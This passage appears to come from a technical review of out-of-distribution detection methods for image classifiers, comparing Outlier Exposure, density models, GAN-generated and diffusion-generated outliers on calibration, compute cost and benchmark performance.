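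They trained another classifier to be unsure about real outliers from the same sources as the test outliers. Its calibration errors were 7.5%, 19.8% and 17.1%, lower than or close to those from ordinary training, so a penalty that pushes predictions towards uniform evidently doesn't have to damage calibration. The damage on the larger sets, if it is real, more likely comes from the generated images or from training three networks together.

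### Including outliers in the calibration test

All these errors were measured on ID images only. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a deployed system should also give sensible probabilities for outliers, so they tested calibration on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, since the outlier's true class is not one the classifier can choose. They compared classifiers trained with and without Outlier Exposure, after tuning each one's softmax temperature on held-out ID images.

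Their mean absolute error is the ECE with about 100 predictions in each bin. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more. Both are in per cent:

| ID data | Mean absolute, ordinary | Mean absolute, with OE | Root mean square, ordinary | Root mean square, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.9 | 2.4 | 22.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 9.3 |
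| CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 6.9 |

Outlier Exposure cut the error by about half or more. Some error is unavoidable on outliers, because the highest of $K$ class probabilities can't be lower than $1/K$. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also rescaled each confidence $c$ to $(c - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which is zero when all classes are equally probable. With Outlier Exposure, rescaling further reduced the root-mean-square error on SVHN (to 3.0%) and CIFAR-10 (to 6.7%), but hardly changed it on the other two datasets, where $1/K$ is small.

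A mixed test can favour a classifier that is badly calibrated on valid images. With the 100 outliers included, classifier A from the first example has an ECE of 45%, because only 45 of its 150 predictions at 90% confidence are correct. B has an ECE of 16.5%, so it looks better. With one outlier for every 100 valid images, A's ECE would be 0.9% and B's 22.9%. The result depends heavily on how common outliers are, and few systems are likely to receive as many outliers as valid inputs.

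The temperature adjustment probably kept the classifiers of Hendrycks and colleagues from becoming as underconfident as B. The adjustment divides all logits by the same number, so it can correct a general lack of confidence but can't raise confidence only for valid images near the boundary. A classifier trained on boundary outliers might therefore benefit less from it. Hendrycks and colleagues used real outliers in their calibration experiment, so it doesn't test this.

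A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no measurements of calibration error after training on synthetic outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) trains on synthetic outliers but compares methods by their detection scores and ID accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) examines a related trade-off by varying the share of training data that contains synthetic outliers. A quarter of the full amount gave most of the improvement in OOD detection without measurably reducing performance on familiar objects, but the best share differed between the two tasks. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) uses "calibration" in another sense, for a step that runs held-out data through the trained network to collect reference scores for the detector.

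## How much do the generative methods add to the cost of training and use?

No detector adds less to training and use than maximum softmax probability (MSP). The classifier already computes it, so it adds no training, no work per input and no settings except the threshold that every detector needs.

Outlier Exposure adds a little training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished classifiers for 10 more epochs (runs through the training data) in most of their image experiments. Text classifiers needed only 2. The CIFAR experiments often used about 800,000 outliers, or 1% of the 80 million web images, alongside 500,000 in-distribution images (50,000 seen ten times). Together, these take about as much computation as 26 ordinary epochs. A collection of only 50,000 outliers worked almost as well.

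The table compares these two baselines with the generative methods. A pass is one run of an input forward through one large network, and the count includes the classifier's own pass.

| Method | Extra training | Settings to tune | Passes per test input | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | none | 1 | confident answers on some outliers |
| Outlier Exposure | 10 epochs of fine-tuning | weight of the outlier loss | 1 | training outliers too narrow |
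| Likelihood | 1 density model | none beyond ordinary training | 2 | simple outliers score as normal |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 density models | mutation rate, weight penalty | 3 | settings suit only some outliers |
| WAIC ensemble | 5 density models | number of models | 6 | all models make the same mistake |
| GAN outliers | generator and discriminator, together with the classifier | weight of the outlier loss, batch size, learning rate | 1 | unstable training, gaps around the data |
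| Outliers sampled as features | at most a very small network | where to sample and how many | 1 | outliers land among the data |
| Outliers drawn by a diffusion model | image encoder, then up to 100,000 pictures or more | as for features, plus picture generation | 1 | pictures don't match the chosen features |

### Weeks of training for a density model

Using a density model means training, storing and running a separate network alongside the classifier. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) say that autoregressive models take a prohibitive amount of computation to train. They cite the PixelCNN++ developers' figure for CIFAR-10 of five days on eight Titan X GPUs, or 40 GPU-days.

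*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) reports training times of about 15 days per run on a single 1080 Ti GPU for versions of PixelCNN++ that also received a classifier's features as input. The models had not converged after 250 epochs of about 1.4 hours each. Going by these two figures, a likelihood ratio would take 30 to 80 GPU-days to train and an ensemble of five models 75 to 200. Current GPUs are much faster, but a brief search found no training time from 2025 or 2026 for a comparable pixel model.

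Tuning the mutation rate for a likelihood ratio multiplies the amount of training, because each rate requires a new background model. Trying five rates means training six networks: five background models and the ordinary model.

Training time also depends on the design of the output. When Salimans and colleagues replaced their mixture of logistic curves with a 256-way softmax, the network had to output 1,536 numbers per pixel. It learned more slowly, and each epoch took significantly longer.

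Larger images require even more computation. Shafaei and colleagues tested detectors on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, and STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide. They shrank both sets to a width of 32 pixels so that they could train and run PixelCNN++ on them, which left a quarter of the pixels in each Tiny ImageNet image and a ninth in each STL-10 image.

Using a trained density model takes much less computation than training it, since a likelihood detector needs only two passes in total. Some detectors without a generative model need more. Shafaei and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for ODIN, five passes for an ensemble of five classifiers, and seven for averaging over repeated passes with dropout. They add that if the training images fit in the GPU's memory, a simple search for the nearest one can be faster than a single pass through a large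 classifier.

The corrections to the likelihood add different amounts of computation. Subtracting the code length requires only a file compressor. Stirring takes eight passes through the density model, one for the image and one for each copy, and shaking takes ten. SPEM adds a pass through a second image classifier and a search of the stored training features.

In return, a density model can't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and an engineer can add it to a classifier already in use. A failed training run is also easy to notice, because the bits per dimension on held-out images will be poor.

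### A hundred trainings for one GAN

GAN outliers add computation only during training, because the two extra networks are trained alongside the classifier and not used afterwards. According to the thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), training on ImageNet-100 took about 8.2 hours for an ordinary classifier and about 13.4 hours, or 63% longer, for one trained with GAN outliers.

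That is the time for one run, and finding good settings can take many. Lee and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ of the outlier penalty from 21 values between 0 and 2, the batch size from two values and the learning rate from three. The full grid has

$$21 \times 2 \times 3 = 126$$

combinations. At 100 epochs each, that makes 12,600 epochs, compared with 10 for Outlier Exposure. Six of the combinations have $\beta = 0$, so the GAN has no effect on the classifier. Lee and colleagues worked with small images, but at 13.4 hours per run, the same search on ImageNet-100 would take 1,688 hours, or about 70 days on the same hardware.

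The networks don't train on the test outliers, so one set of 126 training runs is enough for all the test sets, even though Lee and colleagues picked the best settings for each test set separately. The same paper tries up to 20 combinations of settings for ODIN, but these apply to a finished classifier, so testing them all requires scoring some images up to 20 times, with no retraining.

The GAN method can be run without a search for the best settings. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings in Lee and colleagues' code when they compared GAN outliers with real ones. Outlier Exposure also needed some tuning, but they fixed its penalty weight early on, at 0.5 for all image experiments and 1.0 for all text experiments.

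### Data sets that the GAN could not handle

Hendrycks and colleagues made that comparison only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They left out Tiny ImageNet, the scene photographs of Places365 and all text because DCGAN, the early convolutional GAN that Lee and colleagues used, could not generate such data reliably. Text is also harder to generate because a GAN's generator learns from the effect of small changes in its output, and one word can't be changed gradually into another.

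Shafaei and colleagues left GAN methods out of their evaluation because they did not think they could test them fairly. They considered GAN training an open research problem and could not tell which design choices would be appropriate. Users face a similar difficulty. Someone who trains a GAN and gets poor detection cannot easily tell whether the method or the training failed, because a GAN has no equivalent of bits per dimension and its losses can cycle instead of settling.

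The two decisions date from 2018 and 2019, and GANs have become more stable since. The 13.4-hour run shows that training with GAN outliers is at least possible on ImageNet-100. But a more modern GAN has its own settings, such as the strength of the penalty on the discriminator's slope, and nobody seems to have measured whether it shortens the search for boundary outliers.

### Does joint training harm the classifier?

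If a method made the classifier less accurate, the harm would affect every input it classified, not only training. Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but Pei and colleagues state that joint training harms classification and that the method suits only small "toy" data sets. They give no figures for either claim.

Lee and colleagues' measurements are therefore the better evidence, but they cover a narrow case. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was only about 80% accurate, and a classifier that starts at 95% has more accuracy to lose. Lee and colleagues also report the best test result for each method, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

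There is no particular theoretical reason to expect joint training to reduce accuracy, because at the classifier's optimum the outlier penalty flattens the probabilities without changing which class is most probable. If accuracy does fall, the cause must be the network's limited capacity or the way the three networks train together.

The only other comparison is for object detection. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* reports mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and names objects, for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. It was 48.7 with ordinary training and 48.5 with GAN outliers, a negligible loss.

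Joint training can also change the classifier's probabilities without changing the labels it predicts. Before Oberdiek and colleagues measured calibration for this method, Lee and colleagues reported in an appendix that the expected calibration error on ID images fell from 18.5% to 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3% to 5.1% on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with that of Oberdiek and colleagues, but Lee and colleagues did not report calibration for the two larger data sets where the error seemed to rise.

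Pei and colleagues' method doesn't change the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier stays frozen (91.51% on Fashion-MNIST with and without the method). The discriminator has to stay in use after training, but it works on a feature vector that the classifier has already computed, so the extra work per input should be small.

### Features are cheap, pictures are not

The methods that sample outliers as feature vectors removed most of the training time. These are approximate times for ImageNet-100. The figures for BOOD come from *GOOD* (2025), which proposes another diffusion method, and the rest come from the thesis. The hardware may differ between the two sources.

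| Method | Preparing the feature space (hours) | Generating outliers (hours) | Training the classifier (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | – | – | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| VOS (features) | – | during training | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| NPOS (features) | – | during training | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| GAN | – | during training | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| BOOD (pictures) | 0.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 16.7 |
| Dream-OOD (pictures) | 8.2 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 26.8 |

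VOS and NPOS add almost nothing to training time, but Dream-OOD more than triples it. *GOOD* puts Dream-OOD's total at "exceeding 16 hours" and describes BOOD's time as similar, but the parts it lists for Dream-OOD add up to 26.8 hours, so BOOD is about 10 hours faster. Most of the difference comes from preparing the feature space. BOOD's search for outlier features takes only 0.1 hours, and generating the images takes 7.5 hours.

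More elaborate diffusion methods can take far more compute. *GOOD* reports that NCIS, a successor to Dream-OOD that models the curved shape of each class, needs up to 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs (104 GPU-hours) to compute the embeddings of the training images, before it generates any outliers.

The method in *GOOD* skips the preparation and uses a classifier to steer the diffusion model as it generates each image. This adds forward and backward passes through the classifier for every image. But the method needs only about a fifth as many images as earlier methods, which typically generate over 100,000, so its total computation is comparable or lower.

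Sampling features can also be slow. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* moves each class's average feature vector along directions where the training features barely vary, and searches for the distance at which the result starts to look unusual. It repeats this search for every class in every batch. On one RTX 6000 Ada GPU, the search took 36 milliseconds per batch with 10 classes, 380 with 100 and 3,845 with 1,000.

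An epoch on a data set the size of ImageNet-100 has about 1,600 batches, so the search adds about 10 minutes per epoch. The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes and roughly ten times as many images, which together would raise the added time to about 17 hours per epoch. Generating outliers for only a few classes in each batch could reduce this, but the paper doesn't report a test of it.

The newer methods all still need tuning. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, look for feature vectors that have little support from the training data but still resemble a known class, and turn them into pictures with Stable Diffusion. Their sampler has six settings besides the number of outliers, including how unusual a vector must be and how closely it must match its class.

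In tests on time series, where the method uses the feature vectors directly, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.41 and 0.43 as the threshold for unusualness rose from 0.70 to 0.98, then fell to 0.38 at 0.99. A user could therefore choose the threshold without much care, as long as it isn't extreme. The batch size and learning rate in Lee and colleagues' grid may also have little effect on performance, but their paper reports results only for the best combination.

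## Do the generative methods beat simpler detectors?

On images, generative methods have rarely beaten good simple detectors when experimenters tuned every method without using the test outliers. Many results that favour generative methods come from less strict tests.

Lee and colleagues tuned their GAN and classifier on samples of the test outliers and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, trained a new network for each outlier set. The detection rates for SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN may therefore come from three different classifiers. A user has to choose one classifier before knowing what the outliers will be.

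Choosing the best run for each outlier set raises the score even if the settings have no effect. If AUROC on a given set varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 126 runs in Lee and colleagues' grid would score about 5 points above the average by luck alone.

### One classifier for all outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the experiment using Lee and colleagues' public code with its default settings. They used a wide residual network, a newer design than VGGNet, and tested one classifier on all the outlier sets. They then used Outlier Exposure to fine-tune the GAN-trained classifier on real images from the web.

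All figures in the table are percentages. "False alarms" are the ID images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. The precision-recall figures come from tests with one outlier for every five ID images, so random guessing would score about 17%.

| ID data | Measure | Plain classifier | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
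| CIFAR-10 | False alarms | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Precision-recall area | 51.1 | 59.0 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | False alarms | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Precision-recall area | 27.4 | 33.0 | 44.7 |

The GAN raised AUROC by about 2 points on each data set, and real outliers added another 8 or 9. On CIFAR-10, the GAN also increased false alarms by 5 points. AUROC and false alarms can rise together because AUROC covers all outliers, while the false-alarm figure depends on the hardest ones. GAN training evidently made many outliers easier to detect but made the hardest ones look more normal.

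The classifier in the last column had already trained with the GAN, so its results don't show what real outliers achieve alone. In separate experiments without a GAN, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The starting points differ slightly, but there is no evidence here that the GAN helps once real outliers are available.

The comparison favours Outlier Exposure in one respect. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned its penalty weight on validation outliers, whereas the GAN ran with default settings on a network it was not designed for. Better settings might have helped the GAN, but probably not enough to close the 8-point gap.

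Real training outliers have to be varied, which may be why house numbers failed as outliers in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues used classes from CIFAR-100 as training outliers for CIFAR-10. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and using more than fifty barely helped. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly improved on ordinary training.

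Simple artificial outliers also failed when Hendrycks and colleagues made them by adding noise to training images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier, whereas GAN samples at least improved AUROC.

The same paper reports results for density models and an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's MSP averaged 89.3% without any outliers in training, while PixelCNN++ averaged 83.7% even after training on real outliers. Trained without outliers, PixelCNN++ did better than the classifier on Gaussian noise (100% against 94.7%), but worse on texture images (69.4% against 88.4%) and far worse on house numbers.

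### Three data sets instead of two

Tuning on the test outliers can make almost any detector look good. To measure how much, Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test, which uses three data sets at a time:

1. The detector trains on the first set, which is the ID data.
2. A program chooses the detector's threshold, and any other free settings, to separate the first set from a second one.
3. The detector then has to separate held-out images of the first set from a third set, which it has not met before.

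Every method was tested on the same 308 combinations, drawn from seven image collections and two kinds of random noise. The reported score is accuracy, and half the test inputs were outliers, so guessing gives 50%.

The third set matters because it tests a detector on outliers it wasn't trained on. A network trained to tell the first set from the second was almost perfect on those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the third set replaced the second.

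PixelCNN++ had lower accuracy than an autoencoder's reconstruction error on every ID data set, and in some settings it did worse than guessing. The likelihood paradox can easily produce this result. For example, a threshold tuned to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 might flag 40% of CIFAR-10 images, because the two sets have such similar likelihoods. If the detector is then tested on CIFAR-10 and a third set made up of house numbers, hardly any house numbers fall below the threshold, so accuracy is about (60% + 0%) / 2 = 30%.

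These PixelCNN++ models reached 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, close to the published 2.92, so poor training doesn't explain the result. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that the autoregressive design is the cause, arguing that the model's estimates are reliable only near the training data. But flows and variational autoencoders have the same trouble with images of house numbers, so the autoregressive design is unlikely to be the main cause.

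The autoencoder also had an advantage because its rule flagged both unusually low and unusually high reconstruction errors, which Shafaei and colleagues found improved its accuracy. PixelCNN++ had only a one-sided threshold. Using a typicality test for PixelCNN++ would have made the comparison fairer and would probably have caught more of the simple outliers.

No method did well overall on OD-test. ODIN, the best, averaged less than 80% accuracy, and accuracy fell as images became larger and more varied. Distance to the nearest training images, measured on pixels, beat both the softmax threshold and an ensemble of five networks on average. This distance method worked best on small greyscale images and was close to guessing on the larger photographs. OD-test dates from 2019 and includes neither Outlier Exposure nor GAN methods, so it is stronger evidence against plain likelihood than against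 generative methods in general.

### Generators on a common benchmark

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5. They used separate outliers for tuning and testing, and trained each network three times on the smaller data sets. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
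|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| OpenGAN | 53.7 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| ARPL | 87.4 | 89.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 89.2 |
| VOS | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 94.7 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 90.7 |
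| NPOS | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

OpenGAN trains a GAN on the classifier's features and uses the discriminator as the detector. It did far worse than MSP in every column and was close to guessing on CIFAR-10. Its score on far outliers for CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs, so a single run could have produced a respectable score by luck. Zhang and colleagues list OpenGAN among the methods whose inventors trained or tuned them on test outliers, which may explain its better results in the original paper.

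The failure also fits GAN theory, in which a discriminator's output is undefined for inputs unlike anything it trained on. But OpenGAN's results are weak evidence about Lee and colleagues' method, which discards the discriminator after training. The benchmark doesn't include that method.

ARPL gives each class a "reciprocal point" that represents everything outside the class. Training pushes this point away from the class's own features and encourages outliers to gather around it. A version of ARPL also trains on "confusing samples" from a GAN, but Zhang and colleagues describe the method without them, so their results may not apply to the GAN version. In their tests, ARPL detected outliers worse than MSP in every column, and it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 70.7%.

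VOS is best compared with the energy score of an ordinary classifier, since VOS also scores inputs by their energy. The two differed by 0.1 points or less on near outliers. On far outliers, VOS was 1.6 points better for CIFAR-100, practically equal for ImageNet-200 and slightly worse for CIFAR-10. Its generated outliers therefore added very little here, although they clearly helped object detectors in the original paper.

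CIDER is a natural comparison for NPOS because it also trains for compact, well-separated classes but generates no outliers. NPOS was about 5 points better on near outliers for CIFAR-100 and 4 points better on far outliers for ImageNet-200. It was slightly worse on near outliers for ImageNet-200 and on both groups for CIFAR-10. This is some evidence that generated features help, but the two methods may differ in other ways. The nearest-neighbour detector needs no special training, and NPOS beat it only on far outliers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, by little more than 1 point each time.

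A better method would matter most for near outliers, which resemble the known classes. According to *BootOOD*, simple scores on a finished classifier often stop improving on such outliers. Neither VOS nor NPOS beat the best simple score on near outliers for any of the three data sets, although boundary outliers should help in this case. VOS did match the energy score on CIFAR-100.

Real outliers helped much more, but not in every test. For CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC on near outliers by 8 points over MSP. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. On far outliers, it did no better than nearest neighbours for CIFAR-100 and slightly worse than MSP for ImageNet-200.

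Other training methods worked well without using any outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier also trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached 92.7% on near outliers and 96.6% on far ones, where it beat even Outlier Exposure. Other changes to training, as well as simple scores, are therefore alternatives to generating outliers.

Zhang and colleagues have no results for OpenGAN, VOS or NPOS on the full ImageNet, because OpenGAN has not worked at that scale and they lacked the computing resources to train the other two. The best detectors there were scores applied to an already trained classifier. One of them, ASH, sets most activations in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest. It reached 78.2% on near outliers, compared with 76.0% for MSP. ASH reached 82.2% when the classifier had been trained with AugMix, a standard data augmentation method that was not designed for outlier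 detection.

Zhang and colleagues left density models out of the benchmark because these models need their own networks and training, and because the researchers considered them less competitive and unproven on ImageNet. Järve and colleagues have since tested a density model of features on the benchmark, but nearest neighbours still did better.

### The newest generators

Sun and Liu's September 2026 comparison shows how much outlier generation has improved since Lee and colleagues' GAN. The table gives average AUROC and the share of outliers missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, both in per cent. The GAN, VOS and NPOS generate outliers without a diffusion model.

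| Generator | ImageNet-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, missed | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 67.0 | 85.4 | 69.2 | 87.4 |
| VOS | 90.0 | 49.0 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| NPOS | 89.0 | 44.0 | 85.9 | 46.7 |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0 | 38.8 | 90.2 | 40.3 |
| NCIS | 93.3 | 33.9 | – | – |
| FodFoM | – | – | 93.5 | 34.5 |
| BOOD | 92.4 | 35.4 | 97.4 | 10.7 |
| GOOD | 96.3 | 17.7 | 93.3 | 25.7 |
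| SBOG | 96.9 | 15.3 | 97.2 | 12.4 |

SBOG is Sun and Liu's own method. It measures how isolated a feature vector $z$ is from the training features $z_1, \dots, z_n$ by

$$E(z) = -\varepsilon \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{d(z, z_i)}{\varepsilon}\right)\right),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ controls how much distant neighbours count. With squared Euclidean distance, ranking by $E$ is the same as ranking by a standard density estimate that places a small Gaussian around each training point. SBOG draws candidates around the most isolated training features and keeps the most isolated one that still resembles its class.

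The table shows steady progress among generators, but it can't show whether any of them beats a simpler detector on the same network, because it has no row for MSP, nearest neighbours or Outlier Exposure. The rows also come from different sources. Sun and Liu took published figures for methods without released code, and the rows for NPOS and Dream-OOD match figures from earlier papers.

One of the five outlier sets for CIFAR-100 is a resized version of LSUN. Zhang and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark because resizing left obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Leaving it out here would lower SBOG's average AUROC only from 97.2% to 96.8%, and the GAN's only from 69.2% to 67.5%.

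Outside data are a bigger problem for the comparison, because SBOG and the other methods that use Stable Diffusion benefit from its training images, while an ordinary classifier is trained only on the ID data. A user with access to such a model could also start from a network already trained on a huge image collection. Zhang and colleagues did this with DINOv2, training only a final linear layer on ImageNet. Simple scores then detected both near and far outliers better than they did on an ordinary classifier of the same size. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with the best image generators on equal terms.

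### Where generative methods win

Likelihood beats simpler detectors most clearly on data other than ordinary photographs. With a background model, it beat every classifier score tested on bacterial DNA and on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Plain perplexity beat two standard distance methods on most of the text sets in the AP-OOD experiments. On tables of numbers, a simple flow had the highest average score of 14 detectors. Tables, and often text, have no class labels to train a classifier on, so the simplest scores for images aren't available.

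Generated outliers can also help with time series. Sun and Liu took CARLA, a detector that trains on artificial anomalies, and changed only how it chooses them. Averaged over five collections of sensor and telemetry data, the F1 score was 0.34 with random anomalies, 0.39 with anomalies chosen by distance to neighbours, and 0.43 with SBOG. The two best detectors outside the CARLA family averaged 0.41.

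The scores behind that average vary widely. CARLA with SBOG had the highest F1 score on three of the five collections, but on data from a water distribution system it scored 0.13, while the best detector scored 0.57. The average advantage is small, but this experiment isolates the effect of the choice of outliers, which most of the image comparisons don't.

Among the image results, the strongest evidence for a generator without outside data is NPOS's score on far outliers for ImageNet-200. It reached 94.5%, the highest of all the methods in Zhang and colleagues' main table and 5.5 points above Outlier Exposure. Generated features might therefore work better than real pictures for a user who expects outliers very different from any available collection. But NPOS was about 4 points worse than MSP on near outliers, so the user would need to know roughly what kind of outliers to expect.

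### Do all these detectors answer the wrong question?

Better benchmark results may matter less than they seem to. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may give a dog ordinary features and a confident label.

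A small network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped. Detectors can also make the opposite error and mistake an ID image for an outlier because it is hard to label. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, which makes even a good classifier unsure. Confidence-based scores separated these pictures from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

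To find out whether a better score could fix this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet pictures and the outliers it would have to detect. No real detector has this information. The classifier still couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult outlier sets, and more than 5% error remained with the largest DINOv2 network. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, while a detector such as nearest neighbours can draw curved ones.

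Another of their experiments is harder to rebut. They reduced the features to a few directions, calculated from the ImageNet pictures and one outlier set together. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions that helped with one outlier set made detection worse on others. The features contained the useful information, but nobody could have known which directions to use without seeing the outliers.

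The objection also applies to density models, because they leave out the density of the outliers. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a standard Gaussian and outliers follow a Gaussian centred at 2. A perfect model of the ID data is centred at 0, and thresholding its density gives an AUROC of about 86%. A much worse model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and reaches 92%, the highest AUROC possible for these two distributions.

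The example proves that a better density model can be a worse detector. It doesn't provide a better method, because you would have to know which side the outliers are on to choose a badly fitting model that detects them. A model centred far to the right would fit just as badly and would score 8%.

A similar conflict appeared with real features. Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a Gaussian model of ImageNet features by making each class's cloud of features rounder, and detection improved steadily. Among flows of different sizes trained on celebrity portraits, those with better likelihoods weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

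A generative model can provide scores other than its likelihood. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a flow to turn each image into a noise vector, then test whether the vector looks like a sample from the intended noise distribution. Suppose the flow should produce 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers, but an outlier becomes a vector containing only 1 and −1. Its squared length equals the expected 3,072, so its Gaussian density looks ordinary. A test of fit would reject it because Gaussian numbers should vary in size.

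Bomatter and colleagues report that their method works on single inputs, needs no outliers and avoids the bias towards simple images. This answers the complaint about density, but not the more general complaint that, for any score, there are outliers on which it does no better than guessing.

Outlier Exposure and GAN outliers are meant to supply the missing comparison between ID data and outliers. Although the classifier can still choose only among the known classes, as Li and colleagues object, training on outliers makes its confidence depend partly on the likelihood ratio between the ID data and those outliers. That ratio is close to what OOD detection needs to measure, but the training outliers may still differ from those the classifier receives in use.

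Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra outlier class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. With only two kinds of training outlier, the experiment is weak evidence about training on a large web collection, but it does show what to expect from a generator that covers only part of the boundary.

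Li and colleagues also found that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered images of the known classes, a loss that ordinary detection tests miss. Zhang and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.4 points on unaltered images with the same kind of network and the same training outliers. Boundary outliers might do similar harm, because a blurred image of a dog could lie where a generator places its samples. Li and colleagues tested only real outliers, so this remains a guess.

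How serious the objection is depends on what the detector is for. Someone who wants to avoid wrong answers may be glad to reject an ambiguous picture, whatever its source, so it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label. Someone looking for new species or new faults needs to know whether the input is new, and for them a confident mistake about a dog is a real failure. AUROC values above 90% show that label uncertainty and novelty often go together on benchmarks, but not how often they do elsewhere.

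### Generated outliers as tests

Generative models can also make outliers for testing detectors. A fixed test set of house numbers, for example, contains only some of the possible digits, colours and angles, so a detector may fail on others without anyone noticing. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a generator to produce realistic variations on a set of test outliers, and searches for those that the detector rates as most normal.

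At least seven of the detectors tested were nearly perfect at telling CIFAR-10 from ordinary SVHN images. Their results differed widely on the generated variations, and some failed almost completely in the worst cases. PixelCNN++ and Glow were among the weak detectors from the start because of the likelihood paradox. Several classifiers trained on real outliers also did much worse on the variations than on the original images.

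The results show that detectors with equal scores on a popular pair of data sets can still differ greatly. Because the search looks for the worst cases, the results don't indicate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use. Yoon and colleagues' search also needs a starting set of outliers, so it can expose failures on variations of those outliers but not on kinds that nobody has thought to include.
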